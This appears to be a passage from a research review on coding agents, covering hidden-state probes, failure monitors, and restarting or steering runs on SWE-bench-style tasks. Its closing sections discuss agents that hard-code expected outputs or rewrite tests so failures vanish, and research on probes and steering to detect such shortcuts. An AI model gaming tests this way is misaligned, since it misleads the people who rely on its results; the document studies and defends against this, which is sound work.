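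A network with about 114,000 parameters can predict the type of the agent's next action around 70% of the time without access to the code, the reasoning or any hidden state. A hidden-state probe with the same accuracy on the same runs would therefore not be evidence of foresight. A probe can support that claim only if it outperforms a predictor trained on the visible actions for the same lookahead.

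A hidden state is computed from the text, so a sufficiently powerful predictor given the whole text could always match the probe. A probe that beats a simple baseline therefore shows that the model has computed something that isn't obvious from the text, which a claim of foresight requires.

Agents' habits are also distinctive. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (Badertdinov and Golubev, 2026) summarised the runs of 111 combinations of model and harness with eight numbers, such as the share of actions spent reading files. Matching these profiles across different repositories identified the right combination 85.1% of the time, compared with 0.9% by chance. Differences in the tasks each combination attempted may have made the matching easier. Still, a habit such as always checking the changes before submitting makes an agent's future steps predictable even if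 it has no plan for the particular bug.

### Searching for a better strategy

Researchers can test how a written plan influences an agent by changing the plan, much as they change a hidden state. Bystroński, Piotrowski and Kajdanowicz (2026) did this in *Beyond Discrete Search* with Devstral-Small, a 24-billion-parameter model, on SWE-bench Verified. The agent first attempted each task three times without guidance. The method briefly summarized the strategy from each attempt and converted the summary into a vector. It then shifted the vector, had a model write a new strategy conditioned on it, and ran the agent again with that strategy in its prompt. The method repeated this for up to 50 rounds, using the scores to guide the search.

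The share of solved tasks rose from 45.2% to 70.2%. But the search used the benchmark's own grading tests to score every attempt:

$$S = r_{\text{F2P}} + \tfrac{1}{60}\,r_{\text{P2P}}$$

Here $r_{\text{F2P}}$ is the share of the bug's tests that the new code passes, and $r_{\text{P2P}}$ is the share of previously passing tests that still pass. An ordinary agent never gets these scores. The 70.2% is therefore the share of tasks solved at least once in many graded attempts. Bystroński and colleagues compare it with other models' single attempts, which is misleading.

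Their comparison with repeated unguided attempts is fairer. On 50 tasks that were still unsolved after the first phase, 50 more unguided runs per task solved 17, and 50 runs per task with the search solved 23, including the same 17. If the methods were equally good, all six tasks on which they differed would favour the same method only about 3% of the time. However, the model ran at temperature 0, which makes unguided runs more alike, so resampling at a higher temperature might close some of the gap.

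The result suggests that a different strategy at the start can change code written dozens of steps later. It doesn't show that the agent followed the strategy, because the score depends only on the final code. A single task can take as many as 5,000 steps.

### Keeping a record of the work

An agent can also add to a written record as it works. *StateHarness* (Zou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) added such a record to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Claude Sonnet 5. The agent records its current hypothesis, findings, decisions, related files and unfinished work. The harness returns a short summary, searches for code that a change might affect, and sometimes starts a separate session to look for overlooked evidence.

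| Measure | Claude Code | With StateHarness |
|---|---|---|
| RefactorBench: chains of changes completed | 29.4% | 35.3% |
| RefactorBench: follow-up checks passed | 87.0% | 95.4% |
| Five long terminal tasks: average reward | 0.427 | 0.576 |
| ChainSWE: bugs fixed | 35.1% | 39.5% |
| ChainSWE: working tests broken | 16 | 23 |
| ChainSWE: tool calls per chain | 75 | 96 |
| ChainSWE: seconds per chain | 300 | 383 |

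The clearest gain is in follow-up work, such as updating imports and documentation after a change elsewhere. A record should help most here, because the agent has to return to something it noticed many steps earlier. On ChainSWE, a benchmark of related bugs in one codebase, the gain in completed chains is less certain, because the percentages match a difference of only one chain, 5 versus 6 out of 17. The agent also broke more working tests and took about 28% longer. These comparisons test the record, the searches and the reminders together, so they don't isolate the effect of writing things down.

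A record can help an agent catch a mistake, but the agent may not act on what it records. In one run, the agent had noted that related tests passed earlier, so it reran them after a broad change and found a new failure. It then narrowed the change and fixed the bug without breaking anything. In another run, the agent wrote a compression program that missed its targets. It recorded the mismatch and noted that more calibration might be needed, but stopped without calibrating further.

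*StateM* (2026) describes a stricter harness that divides the work into phases and lets the agent leave a phase only after meeting explicit conditions.

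## Stopping, restarting and steering a run

If the harness could predict early from a model's hidden states or visible text that a run would fail, it could act before the agent used up its budget. It could stop the run, restart the task from the original code, or correct the agent and let it continue, but each of these decisions requires different information.

| Decision | What the monitor has to know |
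|---|---|
| Stop | Whether the remaining chance of success is worth the cost of finishing |
| Restart | Whether a fresh attempt would do better than this one with the budget that is left |
| Correct | What is going wrong, and a change that would help |

Stopping a run requires less information than restarting or steering it. If the agent almost never fixes a certain kind of bug, that is reason enough to stop, even without any information about the particular run. But Srinivasan and colleagues point out that if a monitor can only detect that a task is hard, a filter could do the same job before the agent starts and save all the tokens.

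A monitor that checks a run repeatedly has more chances to stop one that would have succeeded. Two checks that each let through 98% of such runs may together let through only 96%. Ruan and colleagues therefore tuned the thresholds of six hidden-state probes together, aiming to keep 90% of successful runs. In the best cases, this saved 60.2% of the generated tokens in their crafting game and 54.9% in their online store. Much of the saving may come from recognising hard tasks. They didn't restart any runs.

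A restart requires a comparison. Jain and Vedam (2026), in *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer*, write the condition as

$$R(r) > C(t,r)$$

Here $C(t,r)$ is the chance that a run that has made $t$ model calls succeeds within $r$ more, and $R(r)$ is the chance that a fresh attempt succeeds within $r$ calls. A run with a 10% chance of success is still worth continuing if a fresh attempt has only a 5% chance.

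Jain and Vedam calculate that a monitor with 90% accuracy can lower the success rate by 5 points or raise it by 35, depending only on how often the replacements for stopped runs succeed. For example, suppose 50 of 100 runs would succeed without the monitor, and the monitor stops 45 of the failing runs and 5 of the successful ones. If none of the 50 replacements succeeds, the agent solves 5 fewer tasks. If 80% succeed, it gains 40 and loses 5, so it solves 35 more.

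Their data also show how easily a restart policy can look useful. They collected 194 runs by mini-swe-agent on 19 SymPy tasks from SWE-bench Verified. With one model, restarting after 16 calls seemed to raise the success rate by 2.29 points, all of it due to a single failed run. With another model, restarting lowered the success rate by 42.29 points.

### Restarting after 20,000 tokens

Srinivasan and colleagues tested restarts on a much larger scale, using 147,002 recorded runs from four combinations of model and harness. Their predictors used only visible text. One used counts of actions such as opening files, editing code and running tests. Another used the same kind of counts but learned only from differences between successful and failed runs of the same task. They also fine-tuned a small language model (0.6 billion parameters) to read the bug report and the most recent messages.

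All of these predictors had the within-task AUC of about 0.50 after 20,000 tokens mentioned earlier. On the largest dataset, the 95% interval was 0.49 to 0.51 for the predictor trained on same-task differences and 0.48 to 0.51 for the language model. These intervals rule out even a modest signal of 0.55 for these predictors, and early stopping needed 0.84 or more in the simulation by Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues.

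In the same dataset, 88% of the runs still active at that point had already run a test, and 33% had edited the code. A weak signal appeared later, with a within-task AUC of 0.54 after 40,000 tokens and 0.56 after 60,000, but by then only 23% of the runs were still going. Even at the end of a run, the overlap between the agent's changes and the reference fix separated successes from failures with an AUC of only 0.62. The signal therefore appears when little budget is left for a new attempt.

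The researchers estimated the effect of restarts by replaying recorded runs. A policy stops some runs at 20,000 tokens and replaces each with another recorded run of the same task, which starts from scratch. Both attempts share one token budget, so if the budget is 75,000 tokens, the replacement counts as a success only if it solved the task within the remaining 55,000.

The learned policy predicts each run's chance of success from the bug report and the action counts, then stops the runs with the lowest chance. The random policy stops the same share of runs, chosen at random. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved with a budget of 75,000 tokens when the learned policy stops runs that score below the median.

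| Harness and model | Continue | Random restarts | Learned restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands, Qwen3-Coder | 46.2 | 42.0 | 41.5 |
| SWE-agent, Qwen3.5 | 28.7 | 18.7 | 20.7 |
| OpenHands, Qwen3.5 | 27.2 | 19.4 | 20.2 |
| OpenHands, MiniMax-M2.5 | 41.1 | 36.4 | 35.8 |

With Qwen3.5, the learned policy beat random restarts in both harnesses, by up to 1.98 percentage points. This seems odd because the predictor can't distinguish good runs from bad ones.

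### Choosing tasks instead of runs

This happens because the learned policy chooses which tasks to restart. Suppose an agent makes 100 runs on an easy bug and 100 on a hard one. If the runs continue, 80% succeed on the easy bug and 10% on the hard one. A replacement run has less budget left, so it succeeds 50% of the time on the easy bug and 6% on the hard one. Each restart policy is allowed to stop 100 of the 200 runs.

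| Policy | Easy bug | Hard bug | Total solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue every run | 80 | 10 | 90 |
| Restart 50 runs of each, at random | 40 + 25 = 65 | 5 + 3 = 8 | 73 |
| Restart all runs of the hard bug | 80 | 6 | 86 |

A predictor that only separates the hard bug from the easy one still produces 13 more successes than random restarts, because it doesn't restart runs on the easy bug, where restarting does more harm. But it produces four fewer successes than never restarting.

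Srinivasan and colleagues separate this effect from any skill at choosing runs. For each task $t$, let $\bar D_t$ be the share of runs that the learned policy stops minus the share that the random policy stops, and let $\bar v_t$ be the average change in the chance of success from a restart. The advantage that comes from choosing tasks is

$$\Delta_{\text{between}} = \sum_t \frac{n_t}{N}\,\bar D_t\,\bar v_t$$

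where $n_t$ is the number of runs of task $t$ that are still active at 20,000 tokens and $N$ is the number of all runs. In the example, $\bar D_t$ is −0.5 for the easy bug and 0.5 for the hard one, and $\bar v_t$ is −0.3 and −0.04. The sum is 0.075 − 0.01 = 0.065, which is the 13 extra successes out of 200. Nothing remains for the choice of runs to explain.

In the real data, choosing which tasks to restart accounted for 1.75 of the 1.98 points that the learned policy gained in SWE-agent. Choosing which runs to restart contributed between −0.11 and +0.24 points across the four combinations. With Qwen3-Coder and MiniMax-M2.5, the learned policy's choice of tasks made it worse than random, because the policy concentrated its restarts on tasks where a restart did more harm than average.

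Letting runs continue was better than either restart policy in almost every configuration. The researchers tested both policies with seven thresholds and four budgets in all four combinations, for a total of 224 configurations. In 216 of them, continuing solved more tasks, used fewer tokens, or both, and was worse on neither measure. Seven others were ties. In the last one, restarting raised the success rate by 0.0033 percentage points but used 376 more tokens per run.

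The count of 216 slightly overstates the case for continuing, because half of the configurations had budgets of 30,000 or 50,000 tokens. Those budgets leave a new attempt only 10,000 or 30,000 tokens, and at least 91% of runs need more. The larger budgets are a fairer test, and with them continuing beat restarting in 111 of 112 configurations. A restart discards the agent's exploration of the code, so the new attempt has to repeat it with less budget.

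These results cover only restarts from scratch and predictors that read text. Srinivasan and colleagues note that monitors with access to hidden states might behave differently, but the evidence so far isn't encouraging. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found almost no within-task signal in hidden states during the first ten steps. *No Better Than Behavioral* (2026) examined hidden states from 99 runs on SWE-bench Pro for signs that the agent was wandering. It found a weak signal that predicted wandering no better than an easily computed measure of how varied the agent's tool use was.

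### Keeping the abandoned edits

*Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports better results with its FailFast-RestartSmart system. FailFast, the monitor, is a language model with 0.6 billion parameters that reads the bug report and the agent's last eight steps. It learns from the final result and from the share of the bug's tests that the code passes during the run. RestartSmart starts a new attempt when the monitor raises an alarm.

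The operator sets a target for the false-positive rate, which is the share of otherwise successful runs that the monitor stops. At a target of 5%, FailFast saved between 14.6% and 20.4% of all tokens across four models on SWE-bench Verified. Qwen3.6-27B normally solves 66.6% of the tasks, so losing 5% of its successes would lower that by about 3.3 percentage points. For the same model, FailFast saved 20.4% of the tokens, while a rule that used only the number of steps saved 11.4%, more than half as much.

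For restarts, Wang and colleagues also tried a target of 25%, which stops many more runs. The new attempt gets none of the old run's text, because the researchers had noticed that summaries drew the agent back into its earlier mistakes. It gets the old edits as a patch, which it can inspect, apply or ignore. With this patch, Qwen3.6-27B solved 71.8% of the tasks. When it restarted from scratch after the same alarms, it solved 66.8%, almost the same as without restarts.

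The test set had 100 tasks with five runs each. The published percentages correspond to the following numbers of runs:

| | With saved edits | From scratch |
|---|---|---|
| 114 failing runs stopped | 33 now succeed | 23 now succeed |
| 80 successful runs stopped | 7 now fail | 22 now fail |
| Net change in 500 runs | +26 | +1 |

The column for restarts from scratch supports Srinivasan and colleagues' conclusion. Of the 194 stopped runs, 80 would have succeeded if they had continued, and their replacements succeeded 81 times. We would expect this if the monitor had picked out hard tasks but stopped runs more or less at random within each task. The other two models that Wang and colleagues tested with restarts gained between 1.4 and 2.6 points from restarting from scratch, so their monitors may have detected something about individual runs.

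Most of the benefit of the saved edits comes from undoing false alarms. Restarting with them rescued 15 more of the stopped runs that would have succeeded, and 10 more of those that would have failed, than restarting from scratch. Part of the reason may be that RestartSmart doesn't stop a run immediately. It waits for the agent's next edit and then for five steps without another one. An agent that was about to write the correct fix therefore gets to write it, and after the restart the agent only has to recognise that the fix is good. When the researchers stopped runs at the alarm instead, they lost 18.8% of the wrongly stopped runs, up from 8.8%.

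A restart of this kind preserves much of what the agent would have achieved by continuing, so the two studies do not contradict each other. Srinivasan and colleagues tested whether restarts could make better use of a fixed amount of computation, so they discarded the old work and made both attempts share one budget. Wang and colleagues kept the edits and gave each new attempt a fresh budget. Their additional successes therefore took additional computation, and total token use rose by 43.8% for Qwen3.6-27B at the 25% target.

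It is also unclear how much of the 5.2-point gain comes from the monitor. A second attempt that can inspect the first one's edits might help regardless of which runs are stopped. Stopping the same number of runs at random, and offering their edits in the same way, would test this.

### Correcting a run from inside

Correcting a run avoids having to start again, but a prediction of failure doesn't show what the agent should do differently. One approach is to send the agent written advice. Wang and colleagues tested this by having Claude Sonnet 4, a stronger model, watch the run and point out mistakes. The success rate of Qwen3.5-9B rose from 48.2% to 52.4%, but that of the larger Qwen3.6-27B fell from 66.6% to 63.4%. They suspect that the advice disrupted the larger Qwen model's own reasoning.

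*TACT* (Sui, Chen and colleagues, 2026) changes the hidden states instead, targeting two habits that develop in long runs. An agent that overthinks keeps reasoning about information it already has, and one that overacts keeps calling tools without using what it has just read or finding anything new. The researchers labelled steps as overthinking, overacting or well balanced and, for each habit, found a direction in the hidden states that leads from balanced behaviour towards that habit. These directions separated the labels with an AUC of about 0.9.

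During a new run, TACT measures how far the hidden state has moved along each direction and pulls it back if it has gone too far. Luan, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Online Learning for Coding Agents with Aggregate Feedback*, rebuilt the method from its description and give formulas for two versions. Both start from a standardised position along each direction $d$:

$$z = \frac{d \cdot (h-\mu)}{\sigma}$$

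Here $\mu$ is the average hidden state in the calibration data and $\sigma$ is the usual spread along the direction. The version called Cap limits $z$ to the range from $-k$ to $k$. The version called Gate moves it only part of the way, or further than the limit, depending on a strength $\lambda$:

$$z' = z + \lambda\,\bigl(\mathrm{clip}(z,-k,k) - z\bigr)$$

For example, if $k$ is 2 and the hidden state has moved to $z = 2.6$ along the overthinking direction, Cap sets it to 2.0, and Gate with $\lambda = 0.5$ sets it to 2.3. Neither version changes a state at 0.4, so the method does not affect ordinary steps.

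Sui and colleagues tested TACT on SWE-bench Verified, Terminal-Bench 2.0 and CLAW-Eval. On average, the success rate rose by 5.8 percentage points for Qwen3.5-27B and by 4.8 for Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it. The agents also needed up to 26% fewer steps to solve a task.

Luan and colleagues obtained similar gains with Qwen3.5-27B, steering 10 of its 64 layers.

| Method | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
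|---|---|---|
| No steering | 55.0% | 28.1% |
| TACT, Cap version | 62.0% | 32.6% |
| TACT, Gate version | 57.0% | 30.3% |

Terminal-Bench has only 89 tasks, so Cap's gain there is four tasks and Gate's is two. Luan and colleagues report only whole percentages on Verified, although its 500 tasks would allow steps of 0.2 percentage points. The scores may therefore come from a smaller sample, which would make them less certain. Still, a second team got an improvement of about the same size without access to the original code.

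Luan and colleagues' own method chooses the steering strength at every step. It predicts how close each strength would bring the hidden state to the balanced range, and corrects these predictions with the final results of earlier tasks. The method raised the Cap version's scores to 65.0% and 34.8%. Luan and colleagues acknowledge that balanced behaviour need not lead to a successful fix.

TACT shows that changing hidden states can usefully shift an agent's behaviour, but not that those states represented a future edit. The labels describe what the agent is doing at the current step, and the two directions contain no information about which line it will change later. An agent that wastes fewer steps has more left for finding the bug, which could raise the success rate even if it never plans beyond its next action. Steering would be evidence of a plan only if it replaced one intended edit with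 another and changed the steps leading up to that edit.

A successful probe also doesn't guarantee that steering will work. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), a probe could read from the hidden states how strongly a model favoured one action over the others. Adding a direction associated with a particular action made the model choose that action in only 3.6% of cases, the same as for a random direction. Replacing the complete hidden state over twelve tokens worked in 20.8% of cases. The two results concern slightly different things, because the probe measured how strongly the model favoured an action and the steering was meant to change which action it chose. But anyone trying to steer an agent using a horizon probe would face the same difficulty.

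### What a test-result probe can't reveal

A monitor could also warn people that an agent is about to do something they would not approve of. Research on programming horizons provides little evidence about this use, because the four properties that Silva and colleagues predict concern only whether the code parses and how it does on the tests, not what the agent is trying to do.

In the SymPy example, one agent might move the line that uses `kern`, while another adds a special case that returns the expected answer for the inputs it thinks the tests will use. If the second agent guesses those inputs correctly, both programs pass and get the label 1. A third agent that tries to fix the bug but makes an honest mistake gets the label 0. A probe that perfectly predicts whether tests pass would therefore rank the agent that cheated above the one that made an honest mistake.

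Researchers need examples of such conduct to detect it. *Steering Away From Shortcuts*, a thesis from the University of California, San Diego, studies coding agents that write expected outputs into the code or rewrite tests to make failures disappear, and intervenes on their hidden states. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) uses a cap much like TACT's to limit how far a model moves along an unwanted direction while it reasons. The method can also set a minimum, which pushes the model to refer to the written rules for its behaviour when it otherwise wouldn't.

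Silva and colleagues did not test whether hidden states reveal a shortcut many steps before the agent takes it, but their method could be adapted to do so. Researchers would mark the step at which an agent first tampers with a test or hard-codes an expected answer, then train probes on hidden states from $k$ steps earlier. They would compare runs of the same task with and without a shortcut, using only steps before the agent mentions one in its text.

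A probe that passed this test could give a useful warning, but it might not be detecting an intention to cheat. Agents may take shortcuts mostly after several honest fixes have failed. The probe could then predict a shortcut by detecting the failed attempts, before the agent has decided to cheat.
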